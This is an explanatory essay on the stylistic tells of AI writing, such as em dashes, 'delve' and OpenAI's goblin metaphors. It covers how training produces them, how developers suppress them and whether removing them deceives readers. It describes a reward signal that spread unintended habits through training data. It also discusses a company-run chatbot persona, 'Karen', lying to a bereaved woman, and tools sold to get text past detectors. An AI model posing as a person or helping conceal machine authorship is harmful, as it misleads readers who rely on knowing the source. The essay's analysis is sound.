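# Removing the Stylistic Signs of AI Writing: Is It Honest?

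## What the signs of AI writing are and how developers remove them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write prose with recognisable habits. Some use many dashes. Some overuse the same few dozen words whatever the subject, or end articles about an Indian suburb and about electrical materials with nearly the same paragraph on challenges and prospects. Many readers have learned to spot these habits and guess from them that a machine wrote the text. The companies that build the models have begun to train and instruct them to drop the habits. Whether that is honest depends partly on what the habits are, how they got there and who was relying on them.

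### How a model gets a style

A language model writes text one piece at a time, each piece being a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece based on the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, in which the model predicts the next piece over and over in an enormous quantity of existing text. After each prediction, developers adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to make the correct piece more likely. The result, called a base model, can continue an article but makes a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with more questions.

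Post-training, meaning all the training after that first stage, turns the model into an assistant. It shapes how the model answers and much of its style. Developers show the model examples of good answers and train it to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). They also have people compare pairs of answers, and train the model to give the kind people prefer. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Once the model is in use, a developer can still steer it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation.

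*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tests how much of the style comes from post-training by comparing the base and post-trained versions of a Llama model, both released by Meta. Each version was given the first half of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and wrote the second half. The base model used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained model used it 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 4.3 and 124.9. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the scientists who wrote the original second halves.

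Juzek and Ward suspected that models overuse certain words because human raters prefer them. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and asked them to choose between pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they contained. In the 4,039 choices left after careless responses were removed, participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time. That preference is probably too slight for any rater to notice, but training repeats the comparison a huge number of times, so a small, consistent preference adds up. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two Llama versions differ in more than human feedback, and the preferred abstracts may have had some other quality that raters liked. Still, rater preference would explain why a program built to imitate human text ends up with a vocabulary so unlike the human average.

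### What counts as a tell

A stylistic tell is a feature of wording, punctuation or structure that is more common in machine text than in human text and that readers or software use to guess authorship. The volunteers who maintain Wikipedia's advice page *Signs of AI writing* have collected dozens, with examples from articles they had to clean up. They include em dashes where most people would put a comma or brackets, and words such as "delve", the most famous, and "tapestry". *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research which found that two older OpenAI models used "tapestry" at more than 100 times the human rate. Other tells are sentences that deny one description in order to offer another ("It's not a mirror, it's a portal"), vertical lists in which every item opens with a bold heading and a colon, and endings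 that begin "Despite these challenges" and then turn vaguely hopeful.

People invented all of these, and people still use them. A sign of AI writing is a difference in frequency, so it can't prove who wrote a particular text. Suppose (the figures are invented) that people write "tapestry" once in a million words and a model writes it a hundred times. About 5% of the model's 500-word texts will then contain the word, compared with about 0.05% of people's. If the word is missing, the reader learns almost nothing, since 95% of the model's texts lack it too. If the word is there, the odds that the model wrote the text rise about a hundredfold, but the final odds also depend on how common the model's texts were to begin with. If the model wrote one text in a hundred, a text containing "tapestry" is about as likely to be human as not.

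Most tells are far weaker than that one. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in eight published essays by human writers and found rates from 0.33 to 17.12 per 1,000 words. The highest rate exceeded that of all twelve models in the study. Tells are stronger evidence when many appear together. Overused words tend to cluster, and Wikipedia's editors consider one or two a possible coincidence but many of them among the strongest signs of AI writing.

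A detector, which is software for identifying machine-written text, also estimates only a probability, though it may use statistical patterns that no reader would notice. Both readers and detectors produce false positives, which are human-written texts judged to be machine-written.

The second half of the definition, about what readers use, can stop matching the first. *Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) explains this with Asif Agha's term "enregisterment", the process by which a bundle of language features becomes socially recognised as the way a type of person or source speaks or writes. Agha's example was the upper-class British accent, which got its meaning from boarding schools, novels, newspapers and a few centuries of people remarking on how others talked, not from anything in its vowels. Readers are now doing the same with chatbots. They notice a pattern in chatbot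 writing, joke and complain about it, and after a while the pattern sounds like a chatbot wherever it occurs. On this account, a feature needs only enough talk for readers to treat it as a tell, and they could go on doing so after the models have dropped it. According to Wikipedia's editors, "delve" was typical of 2023 and early 2024 but had fallen off sharply by 2025, and newer models have their own favourites.

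### Where the goblins came from

The origins of most tells are unclear, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one of them, its models' habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Staff first measured the habit in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. They were already investigating the model's verbal tics because users had complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming at the time.

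A few models later, with GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures returned in larger numbers, and this time staff noticed that they clustered in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could pick for ChatGPT. Its system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

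A playful prompt could explain that, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked at the training. It compared answers the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. The reward score designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, that score was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness, and creature metaphors evidently scored as playful.

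OpenAI had applied this reward only in the Nerdy condition. Yet as mentions rose there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. The company explains this as a loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
2. The model puts more goblins into the answers it generates during further training.
3. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
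4. A model trained on the examples picks up the goblins along with everything else in them.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as some of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality.

This is OpenAI's account of its own data, and it leaves gaps. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it measures how often the reward favoured creatures but not how strongly. OpenAI also reports no experiment in which it retrained a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. But GPT-5.5's behaviour is difficult to explain unless the habit spread through the training data. Nothing in the loop is specific to goblins, so if the reward had favoured "nuanced" instead, the same steps would presumably have produced a more ordinary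 sign of AI writing.

### Markdown and the em dash

Models' use of the em dash has not been traced in the same way, and there are only theories about its cause. The most developed is Freeburg's, which begins with Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text in which a hash sign makes a heading, asterisks make bold type and hyphens make lists. Much of the well-organised text on the web, on sites such as GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit, was written in Markdown, and models train on a lot of it. Freeburg argues that because Markdown uses dashes of various kinds to mark where one unit ends and the next begins, models learn a general tendency to mark boundaries as well as the notation itself. A model told to write plain prose drops the headings and bullets but keeps the em dash, which is also ordinary punctuation and so isn't covered by an instruction against formatting. Post-training then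 strengthens or weakens the tendency. Freeburg concedes that the em dash isn't part of Markdown's syntax, so the claim is that models learn a habit of marking structure and express it in prose with the em dash.

To test this, Freeburg had twelve models from five companies write essays on everyday topics, once freely and once with instructions to use flowing prose and no Markdown formatting. The formatting disappeared almost everywhere, but the effect on em dashes varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words to 9.10, much as the theory predicts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.09 to 0.19. Two of Meta's Llama models used no em dashes in either condition.

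The Claude result supports only half of Freeburg's theory. Banning Markdown also got rid of dashes, so the two do seem to be connected inside that model, as Freeburg proposes. But under the theory, the dashes should have survived that instruction.

The evidence about base models is thinner still. Freeburg found four em dashes in 8,186 words from the base version of a small Llama model, or 0.49 per 1,000, and none after post-training. Freeburg interprets the four dashes as the latent tendency that Markdown installs. But the human essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000, so it is hard to see the base model's rate as an excess that needs explaining. A deeper problem, which Freeburg acknowledges, is that the theory fits both a model that uses many dashes (post-training amplified the tendency) and a model that uses none (post-training suppressed it).

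Other explanations attribute the dashes to different parts of the training data. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has suggested nineteenth-century books, which were full of dashes. An earlier version of the Wikipedia guide, which the statistics blog FlowingData quoted in October 2025, attributed them to novels in general. Raters may also think that dashes look educated. These explanations could all be true, but the measurements do support the last step of Freeburg's account. The companies draw on broadly similar text from the web, yet their finished models range from no em dashes to more than ten per 1,000 words, so the amount seems to depend mostly on choices made after the first stage of training. If so, developers can reduce the number of dashes.

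### Ways to take a tell out

Suppression means reducing the tells in a model's writing by instructing the model, training it or rewriting its output. OpenAI used instruction and training to suppress the goblins.

GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found what caused the goblin mentions, and employees noticed them as soon as they tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. So the company added a line to Codex's standing instructions. The line, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied out, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such a line is easy to add and works immediately, but it doesn't change the model itself. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for anyone who wanted the model to mention the creatures again.

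How well an instruction works depends on the model. In a further test on four models, Freeburg added the words "Do not use em dashes" to the ban on Markdown. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped using them entirely. GPT-4.1, which had produced 11.51 em dashes per 1,000 words without instructions, still produced 3.86.

Changes to training go deeper and take longer. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that had favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. Removing the reward stops training from encouraging those words, and filtering keeps old answers that contain them from becoming new examples, though a word filter has to allow for legitimate mentions of animals such as frogs. GPT-5.5 needed the instruction because its training was already under way, too late for either step to help.

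The routes also differ in what outsiders can see. The goblin line was in a file that OpenAI had posted publicly, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported on it. A company that keeps its system prompt private could add the same line without outsiders knowing. A change to training leaves no such line to find, so people who use the later model see fewer mentions of goblins but learn the reason only if the company publishes it.

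The last way to remove the signs doesn't involve the developer. Since 2023 other companies have sold tools that reword finished machine text so that detectors are less likely to flag it, and a person can do much the same by hand or by asking a second model. Someone who pays to get a text past a detector usually wants to hide where it came from, while OpenAI was removing a quirk that had started to appear where it didn't belong. A reader who has only the finished text cannot tell which of these happened.

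### The user and the reader

The user is the person who asks a model for text and so knows that a machine wrote it. The reader sees the text later and may not know how it was made. When someone asks a chatbot for a cover letter and sends it to an employer, the applicant is the user and the employer is the reader. When someone asks for a recipe and cooks from it, the user is also the only reader, and suppression does not hide the text's source from them.

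Wikipedia's editors keep finding chatbot answers that people have pasted in along with remarks meant for the user rather than the reader, such as "I hope this helps" or an offer of a template to copy and customise. One article included advice on how to keep its new paragraph neutral and well sourced. These leftovers are about as close to proof of AI writing as a sign in the text can come, and they exist because the user didn't read the answer properly before passing it on. Less obvious signs, such as a dash that mildly annoys the user, reach the reader in the same way and become clues that AI wrote the text.

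Developers cannot easily treat text that users read themselves differently from text that users send to others. Post-training produces one model, which writes recipes and cover letters in the same style, and the developer usually doesn't know which texts will be passed on. A change made to please users therefore also affects the text that everyone else reads.

Some evidence suggests that readers would mind. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* cites a survey on AI and the news in which only a third of respondents were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article, while 55% were comfortable with it helping with spelling. Style also affects trust more directly. Linguist in the Wild points out that people judge from phrasing, as they read, whether a particular person with something at stake stands behind the words. Wikipedia's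 editors also have a practical concern, because they use the signs to find articles with deeper faults. They ask contributors not to merely remove the signs, since "that could just make detection harder".

Readers can also learn that a text is AI writing through disclosure or a watermark. Disclosure is a label or statement telling readers that a machine wrote the text or helped to write it. A watermark is a statistical pattern put into a model's word choices, which software can check but readers cannot see. Both are deliberate, whereas the tells came about by accident, since nobody chose goblins or "delve" to inform the public. But people came to use the tells to recognize AI writing, and a reader with no label or software may have no other evidence. Removing the tells takes from readers something they are owed only if the tells really did inform them and they had some claim to the information,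 however accidentally it reached them.

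## The ethical argument: is removing a sign a form of deception?

A model that leaves out the word "tapestry" makes no false statement by doing so. If removing such signs is dishonest, it must be for another reason, and identifying that reason requires distinguishing between lying, deceiving, concealing and not telling.

### Lying, deceiving and leaving someone in the dark

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending them to believe it is true. A man who wears a wig or fakes a limp may fool people, but by this definition he hasn't lied, because he has stated nothing. Changing a chatbot's vocabulary or replacing its dashes with commas also states nothing, whereas a chatbot that answers "no" when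 asked whether it is a machine produces a false statement.

Deception covers much more than lying. In the traditional sense, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. This doesn't require a statement, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. The deceiver can even speak the truth. In another of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him last night. A person can also say something true in a fake accent and so deceive listeners about something other than what she said. The accent is probably the closest case to AI text with its stylistic signs removed, because the content may be accurate while the manner gives a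 wrong idea of the source.

A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it doesn't deceive anyone. Removing the signs of AI writing therefore deceives only if some reader ends up in the wrong state of mind about the text, and philosophers disagree about which states count. Suppose a reader would have noticed "tapestry" and a cluster of dashes and correctly concluded that a machine wrote the paragraph. If the developer removes these signs and the reader never considers who wrote it, the reader misses a true belief without forming a false one.

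In their 1977 paper "The Intent to Deceive", Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan recognised four results as deception: the other person gains a false belief, keeps one, loses a true belief, or fails to gain a true one. A deceiver can either cause or allow each result, which makes eight ways to deceive. Under this definition, hiding part of a newspaper so that someone doesn't learn of a distant earthquake would be deception, and so would removing signs of AI writing to stop readers from recognising machine text.

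Mahon objects that this treats ignorance and error as the same thing. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Hiding the newspaper keeps a person ignorant, which may be wrong, but it isn't deception. Chisholm and Feehan admitted that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception. Joseph Ellin made a distinction that is more useful for this subject. On the view set out in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, deliberately withholding information is deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion. When it doesn't, the ordinary words are "concealing", for acting to keep a fact hidden, and "not telling", for just not mentioning it.

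By Ellin's test, whether removing a sign is deceptive depends largely on what readers assume by default. Readers tend to assume that the person who signed a letter wrote it, and if that is wrong, they hold a false belief. They hardly assume anything about who wrote the instructions for a washing machine, so removing signs of AI writing there leaves them uninformed at most. These assumptions can change. If people come to expect that any email may be machine-written, an email without those signs will leave them unsure who wrote it, rather than mistaken. Removing the signs would then deceive fewer people, although it would be no easier for them to learn who wrote what.

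### Tells as cues

Biologists who study animal communication distinguish signals from cues. A signal, such as a bird's alarm call, evolved because of its effect on the animals that perceive it. A cue carries information but did not evolve to do so. For example, mosquitoes find people partly by the carbon dioxide in their breath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of signs similarly contrasts the word "WOMEN" on a restroom door with women going in and out.

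Tells began as unintended cues, whereas giving a deliberate signal is something like making a promise. If a company labels its machine-written articles and then quietly stops labelling some of them, readers who trusted the label will take the unlabelled ones for human work, and the company's earlier practice will have misled them. A company that removes dashes from its articles breaks no such understanding if it never offered them as a label.

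People can still come to depend on a cue. Nobody designed the noise of a petrol engine as a warning, but pedestrians learned to listen for it, and blind pedestrians relied on it heavily. Electric cars are almost silent at low speed, which for most people was an improvement, and it would be odd to accuse their makers of deceiving pedestrians. But the European Union and the United States later required the cars to make an artificial sound at low speed, replacing the lost cue with a deliberate signal. Removing a cue can be honest and still leave people worse off in a way that someone ought to put right.

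### Suppression as ordinary editing

The simplest defence of removing the signs of AI writing is that it is editing. According to this argument, most of the signs are faults, and correcting faults in prose is honest whoever or whatever made them. A human editor who kept seeing the same closing paragraph would cut it, and nobody would think the editor was hiding anything.

Many signs of AI writing are harmless in the text where they appear. "Delve" is a good verb, and a sentence with one dash is no worse than the same sentence with a comma. They are signs only because they appear so often across thousands of AI-written texts, which the reader of a single letter never sees. Removing "delve" from that letter removes a clue that AI may have written it, without improving the letter for its reader.

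A defender can answer that users do see the frequency. A person who consults a chatbot every day meets the same verb every day, and repetition is a fault in a body of writing even when each instance is fine. This is a good answer for any habit a regular user could notice, but not for the statistical patterns that only detectors pick up. Users don't find those patterns tiresome because they can't see them, so a developer who trained a model specifically to remove them could hardly call it editing.

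### Taking away a warning

The editing defence is about what developers intend. Critics of suppression can accept it and still object to the effect, because their argument doesn't depend on any intent to deceive. They can argue that developers know some readers use the tells to recognise machine text, and that it is wrong to remove a warning people are known to rely on without replacing it.

Stylistic signs are an unreliable warning of AI writing, because they raise false alarms about human writers and are missing from many machine texts. How well people use them in practice is a question for experiments, but a reader who trusts them too much will suspect some honest writers and believe some dishonest ones. The fact that readers rely on a sign also doesn't always oblige writers to leave it in. If a woman finds her way home by the light from a neighbour's kitchen, the neighbour has no duty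 to her to keep it on.

A reader might have grounds for complaint if losing a cue exposed them to serious harm and the person who removed it knew that. What readers are owed when a cue disappears seems to depend on how much they could lose and what other evidence they have. Wikipedia's volunteers lose a substantial aid because they use these signs to find bad articles. Even a weak warning can be worth keeping when there is no other.

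This argument gives developers a reason to care about losing the signs of AI writing, but it doesn't show that they should keep them. Keeping them would give every user worse prose, including the many who never pass it on, to preserve a warning that often fails.

### Whether the reason matters

Suppose two developers remove dashes from their models' writing, one because dashes are tiresome and the other because they reveal that a machine wrote the text. The resulting texts are identical, and readers of both lose the same clue to their origin.

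On the traditional definition, deception has to be intentional, so only the second developer can be deceiving anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether intent is required, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Chisholm and Feehan thought that people could deceive without meaning to. Many others use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones. On that usage, both developers may mislead some readers, but only the second sets out to deceive them.

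The difference matters because the two developers will behave differently later. If readers learn to spot the machine by its semicolons, the second developer will start removing them, but the first will do so only if they are also tiresome. Only the first could add a label or a watermark tomorrow without defeating the purpose of the change. A company's motives are hard to establish directly, but outsiders can observe some of this behavior. If a company removes patterns that only software can find, or advertises that its text will pass as human, that is fairly good evidence that it aims to conceal the text's origin. Rewording tools sold for beating detectors plainly fail this test, while OpenAI passes it because it was open about the goblins.

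A good motive doesn't remove every obligation to other people. After a few years of public jokes about dashes, the first developer must know that removing them will leave some readers without a clue that AI wrote the text. Similarly, someone who builds a garden wall for privacy, knowing that it will hide a road sign, hasn't deceived any driver but ought to tell the council. Keeping quiet would be careless towards other people, which is different from being dishonest and usually less serious.

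### The duty of the person who sends the text

Another defence is that the duty to be honest with the reader falls on the user, not the developer. The developer doesn't communicate with the reader. The user chooses who will receive the text and under what name, and is best placed to guess whether the reader would mind. Ghostwriting works in roughly the same way. A speechwriter doesn't deceive the audience by writing well. If anyone deceives them, it is the politician, and audiences mostly expect politicians to use speechwriters.

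A speechwriter, however, has a few clients, while a developer may have hundreds of millions of users. The developer can be certain that some of them pass off its text as their own to people who would object, even though it can't tell which ones. Not knowing which users do this is a weaker excuse than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when it is actually dangerous. On one amended definition of deception, Michael has deceived her even though he had no belief about whether the bridge was safe.

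But Michael does want Gertrude to believe that the bridge is safe. A developer that removes dashes because users dislike them needn't be trying to influence what anyone believes about who wrote the text. Because so many people use its model, the developer has a strong reason to take precautions, such as rules against impersonation, but this doesn't make it a party to every user's deception. It becomes much more like Michael if it sells the model on the promise that nobody will be able to tell that an AI wrote the text. So the user carries most of the blame in a particular case, and the developer's share grows the more it encourages deception.

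### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, divides the responsibility similarly. By default, a model should not mislead the user, the developer or third parties, and a person who receives a machine-written email would presumably be a third party. The rule covers deliberate omissions as well as false statements. But the test for an omission is whether it would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth", and the user already knows that the chatbot wrote the email.

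Explicit instructions can override the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want its customers to know. If a customer asks whether it runs on GPT-4, Fred may answer that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred, which hides the model but not the fact that it is a bot. OpenAI comments that the model should comply with such requests "without trying to police the truth", and that people who use its output to mislead others may be breaking the company's usage policies. The same seems to apply to a request to write an email so that nobody can tell a machine wrote it. The model may follow the instruction, and the person who sends the email is responsible for how it is used.

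Two other examples involve an instruction never to use the word "delve", the most famous sign of AI writing. If the instruction is marked as strictly confidential, the model may refuse to discuss it and, if pressed, may deny having seen it. If it isn't marked confidential, the model should admit that it can't say the word. In both cases OpenAI is concerned with whether the model lies about its instructions. The examples don't address whether a third person who later reads the text without "delve" has lost anything. The same part of the document comes closest to a rule on sounding human when it allows natural replies to pleasantries such as "how are you?", as long as they are neither meant nor likely to make the user think the model is a person.

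That wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has since revised it. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the changes of August 2026, which include guidance on teenagers, false premises and being clear about capabilities and limits, along with some smaller edits.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has the same purpose for the company's model Claude but relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rule the company might have written. Its standard for honesty, though, is close to absolute: Claude "should basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, quotes a more specific rule. Claude must never deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must never deny being an AI to a user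 who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another AI character.

These rules protect the person in the conversation. Someone who receives an email that Claude drafted isn't interacting with Claude and can't ask it anything. Anthropic also has a category of "performative assertions", which Mowshowitz describes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* as what Claude says when playing devil's advocate or another character. A draft in the user's voice seems similar. When Claude writes "I was so sorry to hear your news" for somebody else to sign, the signer is responsible for whether it's true.

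None of these rules from either company mentions dashes or stock phrases. The rules apply to style only when it affects what someone believes. They are clearest about the user, who needs the least help because they opened the chatbot themselves. Protection for people who read the text later depends on usage policies, the model's judgement and a general mention of third parties.

### One death, four texts

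How much this gap matters depends on what the reader uses the text for. Suppose a developer has removed dashes and stock phrases from its model's writing because users complained about them, and a woman at a small firm has just lost her father.

When a manager asks a chatbot what bereaved people usually find helpful to hear, he knows the chatbot wrote the answer. Removing the stylistic signs of AI writing therefore misleads nobody and only makes the answer more pleasant to read.

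Next he has the model write an email to the team about who will cover her work, and he sends it under his own name. Some colleagues will wrongly assume that he wrote it, and he has misled them by signing it. But they hardly rely on that belief. They need to know who is working on Thursday and that the manager stands behind the arrangement, which he does. Managers have long signed letters that assistants drafted. Sending the same email to a prospective employer as a writing sample would be different, because the employer would be relying on his having written it.

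Then he sends the woman a condolence note, also written by the model. She takes the words as evidence that he thought about her and her father for long enough to find something to say. If he pasted in the first draft, that belief is false and he caused it. The developer didn't intend this, but removing the old stock phrases helped him, since they might have given him away. A shop-bought card avoids the problem because the verse obviously came from the shop, so the sender gets credit only for choosing the card and posting it.

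The signs of AI writing could also have misled her. Perhaps the manager told the model about her father's allotment, rejected two drafts and rewrote the ending himself. If so, he took trouble over the note, but she would have concluded from a leftover word like "tapestry" that he hadn't.

A few weeks later she joins an online group for bereaved people, where a member called Karen writes to her every night. Karen says that her own father died in March. But Karen doesn't exist. A company runs the account with the same model and hopes to sell the woman something eventually. By any definition, the company is lying. Mahon allows that people can lie to one another through intermediaries that aren't persons, as when someone enters false answers at a bank's cash machine. Suppression protects the lie, though it isn't the lie itself, because odd phrasing might have made her suspicious before she grew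 attached. The developer's share of the blame depends on whether it forbids this use and tries to enforce the ban, and on whether the model admits to being an AI when she asks. The company could also have removed the tells itself if the developer had left them in.

### Replacing the tells with a mark

Karen's case is the best argument for a fourth position, that developers may remove the tells only once they have put a reliable mark in their place. Makers of electric cars had to do something similar when they added a sound to replace engine noise. Readers have a legitimate interest in knowing when a machine is addressing them, and a mark made for that purpose could inform them better than the tells do, which is poorly.

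The security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make a similar proposal for speech in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*. Synthetic voices used to sound synthetic because of technical limits, but they can now reproduce regional accents and, from a few seconds of audio, particular people's voices. Schneier and Raghavan argue that a spoken label isn't enough, because listeners need to recognise a machine from even a second of sound, in any language. They want every talking AI to pass its voice through a ring modulator, which multiplies the sound by a steady low tone. With a 30-hertz tone, a 200-hertz component of the voice becomes two components, at 170 and 230 hertz. This moves the overtones to frequencies that a human throat wouldn't produce, so the voice buzzes but the words stay intelligible. The Daleks in *Doctor Who* got their voices this way in the 1960s, also with a tone of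 about 30 hertz.

Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz and a minimum strength of perhaps 20%. They made their demonstration with a 50-line program that Claude wrote. People already associate the effect with machines after decades of hearing it on television, and the proposal uses it as a deliberate signal.

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher of mind, wanted the law to go further. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called AI systems that pass for people "counterfeit people" and argued for outlawing both making them and passing them along. His model was money. Most of the world's currencies carry a pattern called the EURion constellation, which protects them against copying. Dennett wanted a comparable watermark on AI output, phones and computers that would warn people when they met it, and severe penalties for anyone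 who disabled it. (Some legal duties to disclose now exist, though not on this scale.)

Dennett's reason was that people constantly have to assess one another's claims and actions, and that contracts and obligations depend on someone bearing the consequences. If anybody can produce a convincing fake person at will, that practice is in danger. In a conversation with the BBC's Tom Chatfield, excerpted by jmason.ie (2026), he added that making an AI more human should be "a mark of shame, not pride".

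Some readers at Daily Nous thought that Dennett had undermined his own argument. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does, so they asked why a chatbot should count as counterfeit if treating it as real is useful. Another commenter replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, so he could grant a machine some beliefs and still forbid it to pose as somebody. The reply seems right, and it limits his argument to machines that pose as people. Karen is a counterfeit person because there is nobody behind her who can be held responsible. The email about Thursday's cover comes from a real manager who is accountable if Thursday goes wrong, so taking out the dashes doesn't make it counterfeit. Dennett's remark about shame need not condemn suppressing the signs either, since a model can write less oddly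 without pretending to be anyone, and the remedy he asked for was a watermark.

Text is harder to mark than speech or banknotes. A ring modulator changes the sound of a voice and leaves the words alone, but a written message has little besides its words and punctuation. A mark that readers can see either spoils the prose or is a label that disappears when someone copies the paragraph. The alternative is a mark that only software can find. Developers couldn't reserve the em dash for machines, because people were already using it. If OpenAI had to wait for a mark as robust as the Dalek voice before suppressing stylistic signs, it would still be releasing models that keep mentioning goblins.

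Schneier and Raghavan expect a similar complaint about scammers, who will ignore any rule about voices. They answer that most synthetic speech will come from large companies' popular services, so a standard those companies follow would still cover most of it. The same answer has some force for text. A mark that failed against Karen's owners could still help identify ordinary machine writing, and it only has to work better than the tells, which don't work well. The risk is that once people expect machine writing to carry a mark, they may trust whatever lacks one.

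The word "only" weakens this position. It implies that developers owe readers a mark because they removed the tells, so a company whose model had never overused dashes would owe readers nothing. But the woman in the bereavement group has the same interest in knowing what Karen is, whichever model runs the account. If developers owe readers a mark, it is because their models can pass for people, whether or not those models ever had tells.

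## Measurements of released models: which signs have gone and which remain

Developers' obligations to readers over the lost signs of AI writing depend partly on how many signs have gone, which researchers can count. In *AI Tells* (2026), Gregory Druck, chief AI officer at the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models had written on the same topics. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days after the study came out, so Graphite's update (2026) repeated the comparison with ten models on 9,974 topics.

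The human articles all date from before ChatGPT, so no chatbot helped to write them. Matching the topics keeps a word like "mortgage" from looking like a sign of AI writing just because the models wrote more about houses. Every model received the same fixed prompt. According to Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, Graphite didn't ask any of them to imitate people or avoid known tells, so the results describe how the models write when nobody has asked for a particular style.

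### How Graphite counts a tell

Graphite looks at single words, phrases of two or three words, and "frames", which are patterns with a gap of up to three words, such as "why … matters". An expression counts as a tell if it is common enough and a model uses it at least twice as often as people do, after adjusting for the amount of text. In Graphite's published comparison, a word or phrase had to appear in at least 250 articles in at least one of the collections, and a frame in at least 120. These minimums exclude rare expressions that would qualify by chance, such as one that people used once and a model used three times.

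By this rule an expression can be a tell even if no reader has noticed it. Druck found nearly 13,000 tells across the nine models, and 65% were unique to one model family. The tells included "rather than" and "not simply" for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, "single most" for Claude Opus 5, and "furthermore" for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The update found that Opus 5.5 had almost stopped using em dashes but had kept nearly as many tells as Opus 5.

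| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 | 88% below the human rate |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
| Word-distribution divergence | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Mannered-prose score (human: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's name for metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 score it from 0 to 100 on a sample of 1,000 topics, so the scores in that row are one model's judgment and are weaker evidence than the counts.

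Opus 5.5 uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers did, and "looking ahead the" 40 times as often. It has also lost some of Opus 5's tells and gained new ones. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did. The tells also changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which share only 45% of those Druck found across the two.

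The longer record for Claude shows a decline. Graphite counted 3,746 tells in Opus 4 and 3,059 in Opus 4.6, a drop of about 18%. GPT shows no such decline, since Astra has slightly more tells than Sol.

### Closer to human writing, with thousands of tells

Word-distribution divergence measures how differently two collections of text use words. Graphite calculates each word's share of each collection and combines the differences into one number, which would be zero if people and a model used every word equally often. Opus 5.5's divergence from the human articles is 19% lower than Opus 5's. Astra's is 8% higher than Sol's, which was 0.101.

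The measure ignores word order. Shuffling all the words in the Opus 5.5 articles would make them unreadable but leave their score at 0.052. A phrase such as "is more than a" barely affects the score because its words are ordinary. So a model can move closer to human writing on this measure while keeping its stock phrases.

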